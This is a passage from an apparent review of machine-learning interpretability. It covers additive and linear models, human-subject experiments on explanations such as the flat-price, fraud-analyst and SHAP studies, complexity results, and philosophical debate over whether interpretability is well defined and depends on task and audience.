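Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose criteria for choosing an explanation. A person should be able to describe each of its parts individually, and the parts should combine to give the behaviour of the whole. Someone should also be able to rebuild what each part does from its description, within a chosen tolerance. This rules out uselessly general labels such as "a mathematical function", which apply to every part.

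Among explanations that meet these conditions, they prefer the shortest. They measure length as the number of bits needed to describe the parts and their connections, plus the number needed to relate the parts to ideas that people already have. A new decomposition is an improvement only if it reduces the first number by at least as much as it increases the second. If it shortens the description of the parts from 1,000 bits to 700 but needs 400 more bits to relate them to human ideas, it is worse.

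The dictionary that gives the shortest total description can differ from the one that gives the sparsest. If each input has one of three colours and one of three shapes, specifying the colour and shape separately takes as much information as specifying one of the nine combinations, about 3.2 bits if all are equally common. Six separate latents need a shorter dictionary than nine combined ones, so the total description is shorter. But a penalty on active latents favours the nine, because each input then activates one latent instead of two.

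The effort needed to relate parts to human ideas is harder to determine. Gauderis and colleagues call it subjective because it depends on the reader's goals and knowledge, and they propose minimising the length of the parts' descriptions instead. They prove that this improves the whole explanation if people also find shorter descriptions easier to interpret, but that condition would need to be tested empirically.

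## What experiments with people show

Only tests with people can show whether separate contributions help anyone understand or use a model. These tests measure several abilities, and people can succeed at one and fail at the others. For example, a buyer who knows that a model adds $350,000 to the price of a flat for every bathroom might use this to work out the model's estimate, to predict how the estimate would change with one more bathroom, to notice that the estimate is unreasonable for an unusual flat, or to make a better offer.

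### Predicting the model's output

The bathroom figure comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They ran four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 members of the American public estimated the prices of New York flats, most of them with help from a linear model. The smaller version of the model was

price in dollars = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

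The larger version kept these weights and added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the model's output, but everyone saw all eight features of each flat. For the ten ordinary flats in the main test, the two versions gave the same rounded predictions, so only the display differed.

In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed each of a model's predictions before seeing it. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model made clearly smaller errors than the others. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights, though the researchers had not preregistered this last comparison.

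The eight-feature model is as additive as the two-feature one, and participants could see each of its contributions on the screen. Seeing separate contributions therefore helped people reproduce the output only when there were few to add. Lipton's examples of linear models too large to simulate have thousands of features, but eight may already be too many for members of the public.

People also seem to remember a small set of weights. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants who had seen the two-feature model priced new flats closer to its predictions before seeing those predictions. The researchers suspect these participants had learned the weights from earlier examples.

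### Predicting the effect of a change

In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) tried to measure both simulatability and decomposability. They sent an online survey to university departments and posted it on social media. Each of the 334 respondents answered eight multiple-choice questions, drawn from a bank of questions about 1,000 randomly generated formulas.

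Some of the simulatability questions asked for an output. One, for example, asked for the value of (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine is almost exactly −1, so the answer is about −41. Other questions asked which graph matched a formula.

In the decomposability questions, participants had to say how the output behaves as one variable changes. One question was about 5 × √sin(x − 3.14) as x goes from −1 to 1. When x is positive, the sine is negative and has no real square root, so the right answer is that the function is bounded but not always defined.

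These questions don't test decomposability in Lipton's sense, because x₁ and x₂ stand for nothing and so have no intuitive meaning. They don't test separate contributions either, because they hold all the other variables fixed. A person could correctly describe how x₁ × x₂ changes with x₁ when x₂ is 3 without knowing what happens at any other value of x₂.

Virgolin and colleagues then grouped similar formulas and gave each group a score, the share of correct answers multiplied by the respondents' average confidence. A linear model fitted to these scores gave

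score in % = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings

Size is the total number of variables, constants and operations. Non-arithmetic operations include sine and cosine, and a nesting is one such operation applied directly to another.

| Formula | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| 5x + 2 | 77.1% |
| sin(5x + 2) | 73.0% |
| cos(sin(5x + 2)) | 64.4% |

Adding another constant to the first formula would lower its score by only 0.9 points. In the fitted model, length therefore appears to matter much less than nested functions, yet many researchers measure interpretability by length alone.

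The model is based on only 73 groups of formulas and explains about half of the variation in their scores. The researchers pooled the two kinds of question, so we can't tell from the weights whether nesting makes it harder to compute an output, to predict a change, or both. The scores are also ambiguous, since 64% could mean that everyone was right but only moderately sure, or that 80% were right with 80% confidence. Every operation counts towards both size and operations, so the effects of those two features are hard to separate.

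The model gives x₁ + x₂ and x₁ × x₂ the same score, 78.0%, which is its most important limit for the question of separate contributions. Each variable contributes separately only in the sum, but no feature in the model distinguishes the two formulas on this point. Virgolin and colleagues then used the model to search for accurate and readable formulas on 13 datasets. They judged the readability of the results themselves and did not test it on a new group of people.

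*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports a more direct test, using models of hourly bicycle hire in which the effect of the hour depends on whether people are going to work. The new model has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. Once readers know what kind of day it is, they can find the hour's contribution on a single curve, though this dependence on the day means the contribution isn't strictly separate. The comparison display, from an additive model with pairwise terms, spreads the same effect over one curve and several heat maps.

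Twenty-five people, from novices to experts, answered two questions about each display:

| | Conditional curves | Curve and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| How long before the prediction falls by 50 rentals? | 40% correct | 12% correct |
| The other question about changing the hour | 68% | 56% |
| Both together | 54% | 34% |

The 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert answered 65% of the questions correctly overall with the conditional curves and 31% with the heat maps, so experience with machine learning did not make the heat maps readable. This supports the concern that pairwise terms hide a feature's total effect. However, the model's developers ran the test, and everyone saw the conditional curves first, after five warm-up questions that used only that kind of plot. Participants got 83% of those warm-up questions right, but the questions were about an artificial model, and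 even the better display became much harder to use on realistic data.

### Following good predictions and noticing bad ones

In the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the model was more accurate on ordinary flats than the people using it, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates. The researchers expected people to follow the two-feature model with visible weights more closely than the eight-feature black box, but they found no significant difference in either of the first two experiments. The first had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one.

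The third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured the model's influence more directly. Participants priced every flat before they were shown the model, then saw its predictions and revised their prices. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $900,000 after seeing a prediction of $1,000,000 has moved halfway to it, a weight of advice of 0.5. Again, the weight of advice did not differ significantly between the two displays. It also did not matter whether the black box's predictions were labeled "Model" or "Human Expert".

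People's reports about the model were a poor guide to how they used it. In the first experiment, participants who saw the model's two weights reported slightly more confidence in its predictions than those who used the eight-feature black box, but they did not follow the predictions any more closely.

To test whether people notice a model's mistakes, the researchers needed flats that the model would badly misprice. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom, even when a flat has more bathrooms than bedrooms. For an invented flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, it predicts 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, which is far too much. The researchers measured how far people's own estimates departed from this figure.

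| Experiment | Before giving a final price, participants… | Effect of seeing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | guessed the model's prediction | smaller corrections |
| 2 (lower prices) | guessed the model's prediction | smaller corrections |
| 3 | set their own price before meeting the model | no significant effect |
| 4, no warning | saw the model's prediction | smaller corrections |
| 4, warning | also read that the flat was unusual | no significant effect |

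In three of the five cases, people who could see exactly how the model reached its price were worse at correcting it. The evidence from a less extreme flat is mixed. The flat had one bedroom and two bathrooms and sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. In the first two experiments, seeing the model's weights did not significantly change how far people moved from its prediction, but those who saw them ended up further from the true price. People with no model did best on this flat.

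The researchers had two explanations for the conflict between the third experiment and the first two. One is anchoring, since people who could see the weights had just worked out the model's excessive price and still had it on the screen when they gave their own. The other is information overload, where the weights distract people from the flat itself. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the step of guessing the model's price, and the harm remained, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. A warning about the flat's unusual layout largely removed the harm, which supports overload. In the third experiment, pricing each flat unaided may have had the same effect as the warning.

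The weights were still useful for finding the model's mistakes, since the researchers designed the odd flats by looking at the large weight on bathrooms. But they were looking for weaknesses, while the participants were pricing one flat after another. The experiments therefore show only that untrained people don't automatically use visible contributions to detect errors during another task, at least for this model and this kind of decision.

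### Data scientists looking for faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company. Each explored census data on income and a model trained to predict who earned more than $50,000. Six had an additive model with its curves, and five had SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model. The researchers had tampered with the data, and they asked questions that should have led participants to the problems.

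| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| The data came from 1994 and might not fit current incomes | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified people are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Some missing ages had been filled in with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Two columns recorded the same education | 3 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 |

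These counts are generous because any expression of confusion or suspicion was enough to be counted. Participants nevertheless rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

The filled-in ages are especially informative because the fault was visible. The researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the plot at that age. One participant with the additive model saw it and wrote: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This person had read the curve correctly but took it as a reason to believe the pattern. By contrast, when the pneumonia researchers saw a similar oddity in their model's heart-rate curve, they went back to the records to find the cause.

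Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Those shown additive curves answered more questions about the plots correctly than those shown SHAP plots, and reported less mental effort. This is evidence for additive models, although the two groups saw different models as well as different plots.

Few people in either group could explain the scores. Only 1.9% accurately described the score axis on the plots for single features, and 5.6% did so on the charts for individual cases. About half did not understand these axes at all, and many of them mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true outcomes. In the smoking example, a similar mistake would be to read age's contribution of 0.5 in log odds as a 50% risk of disease.

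The researchers rearranged the feature names for about half of the participants so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, and the difference was larger with the additive model than with SHAP. But they rated the model about as ready for use as the others did. Across the survey, about two-thirds of the ratings were favourable. Participants with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

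Every participant had one of the two tools, so the study can't show whether people would have found more or fewer faults without plots. It also didn't test whether experts who edit the model by redrawing a curve end up with a better one, which takes more than reading the curve correctly.

### Decisions by professional analysts

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, came closer to ordinary working conditions. Their 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, one of them of real financial transactions. For each case, they decided whether there was a risk and stated how confident they were. The screen showed either no explanation or a bar chart of Shapley values with reasons in words. The study compared eight versions of the Shapley values, which differ in what replaces a missing feature.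 Four of them give an idea of the results:

| Replacement for a missing feature | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Clear explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar cases | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

The figures are odds ratios. The first two columns compare each version to giving no explanation, so 1.49 means the odds of reporting a higher level of confidence rose by 49%. The last column compares each version to the average explanation.

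None of the eight versions significantly improved accuracy, and none reliably saved time on the slowest cases. But these results are quite uncertain. If analysts were right 80% of the time without an explanation, the result for "values from similar cases" would be compatible with accuracy anywhere from about 73% to 85%, so the study rules out a large benefit more convincingly than a small one. Being a professional analyst made no significant difference to accuracy. Analysts were much more likely to be wrong when the model's score was far off.

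The paper's abstract calls the rise in confidence consistent, but the rise was substantial for only some versions, and one had an odds ratio of just 1.02. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine. Their concern is reasonable if confident analysts check less carefully, but higher confidence alone doesn't prove that they did.

The researchers also tested whether common technical measures of a good explanation predict how people respond to it. None was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that gave most of the credit to a few features were associated with lower confidence, contrary to the usual assumption that short explanations are easier to use.

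By contrast, *MorphoSHAP* (2026), a study of image classifiers, found that the choice of attribution method had a statistically significant effect on the accuracy of its 42 participants, though not on their speed. Participants also strongly preferred the heat maps from the paper's own method. Both results can be right, because attributions for images and for tables may help people in different ways. A difference between methods also doesn't show that any of them is better than no explanation, which is what the fraud study tested.

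In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), specialists reviewing explanations of recommended machine settings consistently skipped the breakdown by feature and looked for the final recommendation. One reviewer with no background in SHAP found the section on what the values meant unclear. The developers responded by removing the raw values, rounding the numbers and opening with a one-sentence summary. These changes probably make the explanations easier to act on, but they give a specialist who doubts a recommendation less to check it against.

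## Whether interpretability comes in degrees

Most people who work with models would say that the hospital's two-feature rule is more interpretable than a neural network with a billion parameters. The word "more" suggests that every model can be ranked on a single scale. If so, a hospital could ask for the most interpretable model that is accurate enough, and software could search for it.

The scale can't simply rank families of model, with linear models at the top and neural networks at the bottom. Lipton observed that a large linear model or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact network, and the rule about two dangerous medicines gives an extreme example. A network with a single unit can compute it:

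output = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The output is 1 for a patient on both medicines and 0 for everyone else. Barceló and colleagues use units like this in their proofs to build "and" rules out of networks. Almost anyone would find this network easier to understand than a linear model with 500 terms.

### Sums and partitions

Räz deliberately defines interpretability narrowly, as a person's understanding of the function that a trained model computes, and asks whether it comes in degrees. A person understands a function to the extent that they can say how changing an input changes the output, or predict its general behaviour without calculating, for example from a graph. Others must be able to learn and check this ability, so a mere feeling of understanding doesn't count.

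Räz then looks for what linear models and small decision trees have in common, since researchers regard both as highly interpretable. It isn't a mathematical property of their functions, because a small tree need not be linear, smooth or continuous, and its output may rise and then fall as a feature increases. When the features are continuous, as he assumes, the only functions in both families are constants, such as a model that predicts a stay of five days for everyone.

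Räz concludes that people grasp a linear model from the bottom up, learning what each feature adds to the sum until they know the whole function, but grasp a tree from the top down, through the way it divides the possible inputs into groups. A reader of the hospital's small tree first sees that it sorts patients into four groups by age and manner of arrival, then reads off the stay for each group. Someone also has to limit a tree's size, because a tree that can grow without limit can fit almost any set of training cases perfectly, whereas a linear model's size is fixed by its list of features.

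With yes-or-no features, however, a function that isn't constant can take both forms. Suppose a tree asks whether a patient is over 65 and whether they came by ambulance, and predicts 8, 5, 4 or 1 days:

| | Came by ambulance | Walked in |
|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 8 days | 5 days |
| 65 or under | 4 days | 1 day |

These are exactly the predictions of the linear model 1 + 4 × over 65 + 3 × ambulance. Nothing in the tree's diagram distinguishes it from the earlier tree with stays of 9, 4, 3 and 2 days, whose features interact. Friedman (1990) complains in *Multivariate Adaptive Regression Splines* that a reader can't tell from a tree's diagram whether the function is nearly additive or full of complicated interactions.

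The choice of form matters much more when there are more features. A linear model of ten yes-or-no features needs ten weights and an intercept. If no weight is zero, a tree for the same function needs 1,024 final groups, because every feature changes every prediction. The degree of interpretability therefore depends on how the function is written as well as on the function itself.

### MARS, a mixture of the two

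Friedman's method, known as MARS, combines features of linear models and trees. Its building blocks are hinges, functions that are zero on one side of a threshold and a straight line on the other. For example, max(0, age − 50) is 0 up to age 50 and then rises by 1 a year. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with a constant.
2. Choose a term already in the model, a feature and a threshold. Add two new terms, which are the chosen term multiplied by each of the two hinges that meet at that threshold. Of all the possible choices, take the one that most reduces the error.
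3. Repeat until the model is larger than it needs to be.
4. Delete terms one at a time, and keep the version with the best balance of error and size.

The important difference from a tree is in step 2. When a tree splits a group, the two new groups replace the old one, so the terms involve more and more features as the tree grows. MARS keeps the old term, and can go back to the constant at any time to add another effect of a single feature. The result might be

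days = 2 + 0.1 × max(0, age − 50) + ambulance + 0.05 × max(0, age − 50) × ambulance

For a 70-year-old who came by ambulance, this gives 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 days. Grouping the terms that involve the same features gives a curve for age, an effect for arriving by ambulance and a joint effect, each of which a reader can plot separately.

For step 4, Friedman divides the average squared error by (1 − C/N)², where N is the number of training cases. C is the number of coefficients plus a penalty for each term, usually 3, because choosing thresholds also fits the model to the data. With 100 cases, a model with 4 terms has C = 5 + 12 = 17, and one with 10 terms has C = 11 + 30 = 41. If their average squared errors are 5 and 4, their scores are about 7.3 and 11.5, so the smaller model has the better (lower) score despite its larger error.

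Räz reads too much into Friedman's version of this penalty in interpreting it as the sum of two kinds of simplicity, one from linear models and one from trees, with no theory of how to weigh them. Both parts of C grow with the number of terms, and a product of three features adds as much to C as one more bend in the age curve. Raising the penalty per term gives smaller models without favouring either kind of simplicity, and Friedman found that accuracy hardly changed for values between 2 and 4.

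Räz's trade-off is easier to see in another MARS setting, which limits how many features a term may multiply. With a limit of one, MARS produces an additive model. A higher limit allows interactions like those in a tree. The user has to choose the limit and can use accuracy as a guide, but accuracy can't show which model is easier to understand.

### Four dimensions and three models

From these cases, Räz extracts four dimensions that affect how well a person can grasp a model: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how far the effect of a single feature departs from a straight line, and the order and complexity of the interactions. Other things being equal, more of any of these makes a model harder to understand. But other things are rarely equal, as three ordinary models show:

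| | Tree with 3 splits | Linear model with 500 terms | Additive model with 10 curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs used | at most 3 | 500 | 10 |
| Size | 3 questions, 4 predictions | 501 numbers | 10 graphs |
| Effect of one feature | jumps | straight line | any shape |
| Features that interact | up to 3 | none | none |

The tree is the smallest and has the fewest inputs, but it is the only one with interactions. The linear model has the simplest effects but by far the most inputs. The additive model has fewer inputs than the linear model but more complicated effects. In any pair of the three, each model is simpler than the other in some respect.

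Interactions may be the most important dimension, since people can't easily plot an effect of more than two features, but ranking models by interactions alone would misplace some of them. Räz points out that it would put a small tree below every additive model, although a tree with three splits is among the easiest models to follow. The tree's interactions may be of high order, but they are simple because they consist of a short series of yes-or-no questions.

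Another approach is to combine the dimensions into one score, which requires deciding how many extra inputs are as bad as one more bend in a curve or one more interaction. Virgolin and colleagues estimated such trade-offs for short formulas from people's answers to two types of survey question. Nobody has established trade-offs that hold for trees, curves and weights alike.

The dimensions do settle some comparisons. A linear model with 10 terms is easier to grasp than the same model with 490 more, and straight lines are easier than curves for the same features. Räz places deep neural networks at the least interpretable end of all four dimensions, because they usually have many inputs, a huge number of parameters, strong nonlinearity and high-order interactions. The common claim that a small linear model is more interpretable than a large image classifier therefore holds however the dimensions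 are weighted. So interpretability can come in degrees without a single scale, because only some pairs of models have a definite order.

Räz adds that a yes-or-no definition of "interpretable" would be even harder to find. It would need both a single degree of interpretability for each model and a principled cut-off.

### Counting terms

Researchers who need to put a number on interpretability usually count something, such as nonzero weights, questions in a tree or operations in a formula. Counts work well for comparing models in the same family, but comparisons between families depend on the unit. The ten-curve model has a size of 10 if each curve counts once. If each curve is a series of 100 steps and each step counts, its size is 1,000, twice that of the linear model. The count also depends on how a function is written, since the same function can have 11 numbers as a sum and 1,024 groups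 as a tree.

### The cost of answering questions

Barceló and colleagues proposed a definition that compares families of models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their predictions. This avoids some of these problems, because the difficulty of a question doesn't depend on whether a curve counts as one part or a hundred. But the definition ranks trees and linear models differently for different questions, so it doesn't give a single scale either.

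Computational complexity can distinguish models within a family, but only coarsely. The usual categories of difficulty don't separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore used a finer theory, which treats the number of changed features as small. They proved that finding the fewest changes that flip a decision is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. The proof assumes an unproved conjecture and limits the precision of the weights. It doesn't establish whether the problem is harder for networks with 12 layers than for networks with 6.

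The precision of a model's weights can matter as much as its size. Suppose a linear rule has 30 yes-or-no features, and someone wants to know how many of the roughly one billion possible inputs get a yes. This question is hard for linear models in general. But if every weight is a whole number from 0 to 10, the total can take at most 301 values, and a computer can go through the features one at a time, counting the ways to reach each total, in about 9,000 steps. Rounding the weights this way makes the question easy without removing any features.

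Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, applied the same approach to additive models. One might expect every question about such models to be easy, since their contributions are separate. The answer turns out to depend on the question, the type of curve and the values that the features can take:

| Question | Few values per feature, any curves | Continuous features, splines | Continuous features, neural networks |
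|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest set of features that guarantees the decision | easy | easy | hard |
| Fewest changes that flip the decision | easy | easy | hard |
| Whether a feature ever affects the decision | hard | easy | hard |
| Shapley values of the score | easy | easy | hard |
| Shapley values of the decision | hard | hard | hard |

To answer the first two questions, we need only the highest and lowest values of each curve, which show how far each feature could move the total. If ten features have five possible values each, a computer can find these values by checking 50 contributions instead of almost ten million combinations. For a spline, simple algebra gives these values.

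A neural network can represent a much more complicated curve. Each layer can fold its input in half, like a strip of paper, so 20 small layers can produce a curve with over a million straight segments. No known method quickly finds the lowest point of every such curve.

Bassan and colleagues state the same result for explainable boosting machines, but it is hard to see how it could hold for the usual kind of these machines. The trees for one feature split its range at listed thresholds. The sum of those trees is a step function with at most one more step than there are thresholds, so a computer can check every step.

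The last two rows differ because a decision adds a threshold. The score x₁ + x₂ is additive, and its Shapley values are its centred contributions. But a warning that appears when the score reaches 2 is the same as the medicine rule, so its features interact. If a hospital uses an additive model to make yes-or-no decisions, each feature therefore contributes separately to the score but not to the decision.

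Thresholds also explain the odd result in the third row. Suppose a rule flags a patient when 3a + b is at least 3. If a and b can only be 0 or 1, b never affects the decision, even though it has a weight of 1. Such cases are hard to detect in larger models. If a can also be 0.9, b can change the decision, because the total is 2.7 when b is 0 and 3.7 when b is 1.

These theorems partly support the belief that additive models are more interpretable than ordinary networks. When features have few possible values, four of the five questions are easier for additive models by some measure, and three of them become easy. With continuous features, Bassan and colleagues found an advantage only for the first question.

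The approach has two weaknesses as a measure of human understanding. First, it describes how the worst-case work grows as models get larger, so it can't be used to assign a degree of interpretability to a single model. A computer can answer all these questions about one three-split tree in an instant. Second, the approach can register differences that people would barely notice. Grouping ages into one-year bands can move a neural additive model from the last column of the table to the first, yet a doctor would see almost the same curve. The results are more useful as advice to developers about which explanations their software can deliver.

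### Is the concept at fault?

If no measure gives a single scale, perhaps the concept is defective. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton considers two explanations for why many papers call models interpretable without defining the term. Either everyone agrees on a definition that nobody has written down, or the term is ill-defined and such claims have a "quasi-scientific character". He chooses the second because the papers give different reasons for wanting interpretability and describe it in different ways.

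The philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020) goes further in *Against Interpretability*. She first argues that "interpretable" and related words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can judge whether a technical property, such as a small number of terms, correctly defines it.

Part of the trouble is that people may want to understand different things. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, reports her distinction between the causes of an output and its justification. A full account of the pathways through a network may not justify its answer, just as a person doesn't give their reasons by describing how their neurons fire.

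Krishnan's second argument is that interpretability is usually a means to something else, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination, and that treating the lack of interpretability as the problem hides other ways to achieve these goals. For example, an employer could compare a hiring model's decisions with the records to check whether it rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, without examining the model's weights. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues similarly that opacity in medicine matters to the extent that it may prevent a model from working on new patients or prevent doctors and machines from making good decisions together.

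Räz agrees with Lipton that interpretability is not one thing, and presents his two paradigms as further evidence. But he denies that this makes interpretability ill-defined or not worth pursuing. He compares it to mathematical proof, where different theorems need different methods but mathematicians can still check whether a given proof is acceptable. Likewise, people come to understand a tree and an additive model in different ways, but it is clear in each case what they understand.

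The comparison with proofs is weaker than it looks, because proofs use many methods but must all meet one standard, that each step follows from what came before. Räz himself finds that linear models and trees share no such standard. His cases do show that one can state precisely what a reader of an additive model knows, namely how the output changes with one feature, whatever the values of the others. This supports claims about one family of models, but not claims that compare families.

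Räz and Lipton disagree less than their words suggest. Lipton objects to papers that use the term "interpretability" without choosing a meaning, and his remedy is to choose one. Räz does this and shows that the chosen meaning can be clear. The term can be ill-defined in general use even though several of the ideas behind it are well defined.

Räz only partly answers Krishnan's first argument. He starts from four model families that a standard textbook describes as interpretable and looks for the properties that make them so. This can clarify experts' judgement, but it can't show that they are right. Showing that would require tests with people. In the experiments on the prices of flats, people who saw all eight weights of a linear model predicted its output worse than people who saw none. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) respond to the conceptual problem by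 proposing a general theory, and argue that neural networks are explainable.

In response to the second argument, Räz says that interpretability is a goal in its own right. But one of his reasons is that people can't challenge predictions they don't know. This makes interpretability a means to challenging decisions, which is close to Krishnan's own position. She also says she has not made a decisive case for giving up the concept.

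Calling interpretability a means does not show that other means would work as well. In the pneumonia data, a team that suspected a problem with asthma could have found it in any model by changing that one entry and comparing the predictions. But the 1990s team missed similar patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain, which later showed up in the curves. When people know what to test for, such as discrimination or a particular error, a test can replace a readable model. Krishnan's argument is much less persuasive for faults nobody has thought of yet.

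## How interpretability depends on task, audience and domain

People may study a model to repair it, dispute one of its decisions or learn something from it, and a list of feature contributions that is right for one purpose can mislead for another. The list's value also depends on who reads it and what people in the field already know.

### The task

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system "in understandable terms to a human". The definition does not mention features or sums, and it does not specify who the human is or what they want. They approach those two questions by asking why anyone needs interpretability.

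"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" argues that the need for interpretability arises because the formal statement of a problem is often incomplete. A machine that sorts letters by postcode needs no explanation, because people have tested it thoroughly enough to trust it. A lender that wants a fair model does need explanations, because nobody can write everything that fairness involves into the training objective. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain they are about a missile's position, but such a calculation can't account for a consideration that the objective leaves out. Lipton described a similar mismatch between training objectives and real ones.

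Doshi-Velez and Kim also distinguish three levels of evidence that a method is interpretable:

| Level | Who takes part | What they do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | People who do the real job | The real task, or part of it | Fraud analysts reviewing transactions |
| Human-grounded | Often members of the public | A simplified task | Guessing a model's price for a flat |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A computer measures a proxy | Counting the terms in a formula |

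The third level takes the fewest resources, but it depends on the other two. Having few terms is evidence of interpretability only if experiments have shown that people do better with fewer terms on a similar task. The paper lists several factors that might make tasks similar, such as whether the person needs to understand one case or general patterns, how much they know, and how much time they have, which may be a minute for a doctor at a bedside or days for a scientist.

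Doshi-Velez and Kim leave open whether it matters to people that the parts of an explanation combine linearly, and they treat the value of such a property as something to test. Lou and colleagues had defined interpretability five years earlier in terms of the separate contributions of a model's features.

A simple model shows how much the task matters. Suppose a hospital's model adds two days to a patient's predicted stay for every degree their temperature is above 37°C.

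A list of each feature's contribution suits debugging because the engineer is asking what the model computed. If one ward's thermometers start to send readings in Fahrenheit, a healthy patient's 98.6 adds 2 × 61.6, or about 123 days, to the prediction. An engineer who sees this contribution knows at once where to look.

Separate contributions are very useful to someone who contests a decision by disputing one entry. Suppose a patient says that the nurse wrote down 39 instead of 38. If each feature contributes separately, correcting the entry lowers the prediction by two days, whatever the patient's other features are. In a model with interactions, someone would have to rerun the model with all the patient's details to find the effect.

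*Learning about the world.* A drug that lowers a patient's fever by one degree also lowers the model's predicted hospital stay by two days, but it may do nothing for the infection that is keeping the patient there. Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, make the same point about diagnosis, that changing a symptom can change a system's output without curing the disease. A reader who takes the two days as the benefit of the drug is mistaken, even though the list of feature contributions accurately describes the model's prediction.

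### The audience

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, distinguish six roles that people can have in relation to a machine learning system. One person may have several of them. In the case of a loan, the roles are roughly as follows:

| Role | Who has it | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | The lender or its software supplier | How to improve the model |
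| Operator | Staff who deal with customers | Whether they have entered the right data, and what to pass on |
| Executor | Senior staff who set the lending rules | Whether the decisions are good ones |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Why the lender refused, and how to change or challenge that |
| Data-subject | Past borrowers whose records trained the model | How their data affect decisions about others |
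| Examiner | A regulator or ombudsman | Whether the system follows the rules |

A list of feature contributions shows the effect of an input, so it doesn't help data subjects, such as past borrowers, who want to know the effect of a training record. That effect also depends on the type of model. Deleting a record changes a nearest-neighbour model immediately, but it changes a neural network only after retraining.

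Zhou and Danks group people by their goals instead of their jobs. Engineers want to change a system, so they need to know its internal processes. Users need to know what it is for and when it works well. "Affectees", the people whose lives the system affects, can at most change the inputs, so they need to know how different inputs would have changed the output. Zhou and Danks conclude that intelligibility is not an intrinsic property of a system.

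To show what affectees can ignore, they use the function x² − y², which many algorithms could compute. If x is 3 and y is 2, one program might calculate 9 − 4 and another (3 + 2) × (3 − 2), and both give 5. For someone who only wants to know what happens when x changes, the features make separate contributions in both cases. But an engineer repairing the second program has to deal with a product of two quantities that each involve both features.

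Zhou and Danks accept that, on their view, a false statement can make a system more intelligible if it helps people reach their goals. Most simplifications are false, strictly speaking, and many are harmless. They still recommend true information as the default. This default matters most when the writer of an explanation has different interests from the reader, because the reader usually can't tell a simplification that helps them from one that suits the writer.

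Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, put the recipient into the definition itself:

explainability = reasoning (transparency | background knowledge)

A model or method supplies transparent information, and a person reasons about it using what they already know. A linear model with a reasonable number of features is transparent, but it explains something only to a reader who knows what its coefficients mean, how the features were scaled and how correlation between features affects the coefficients. Sokol and Flach cite a study in which a drawing of a decision tree misled people without technical training into thinking that the first question was the most important. The data scientists who mistook log odds for predictions, in the survey by Kaur and colleagues, had a similar problem, because they could see the features' contributions but lacked the knowledge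 to use them.

### A secret model and a truthful reason

People may disagree about how much an explanation should contain even when they all understand it. An applicant wants to know exactly why a lender refused a loan. The lender may fear that applicants will game the model, or that a competitor will submit many applications and use the answers to build a copy of the model.

Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, try to explain decisions to applicants while revealing little about the model. Their method works on models made of rules, such as "refuse if income is below $5,000". Telling an applicant this rule would reveal how the model treats everyone with such an income. The method instead adds conditions that the applicant also meets, chosen so that the explanation covers as few other people as possible. A 19-year-old refused under this rule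 might be told "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under".

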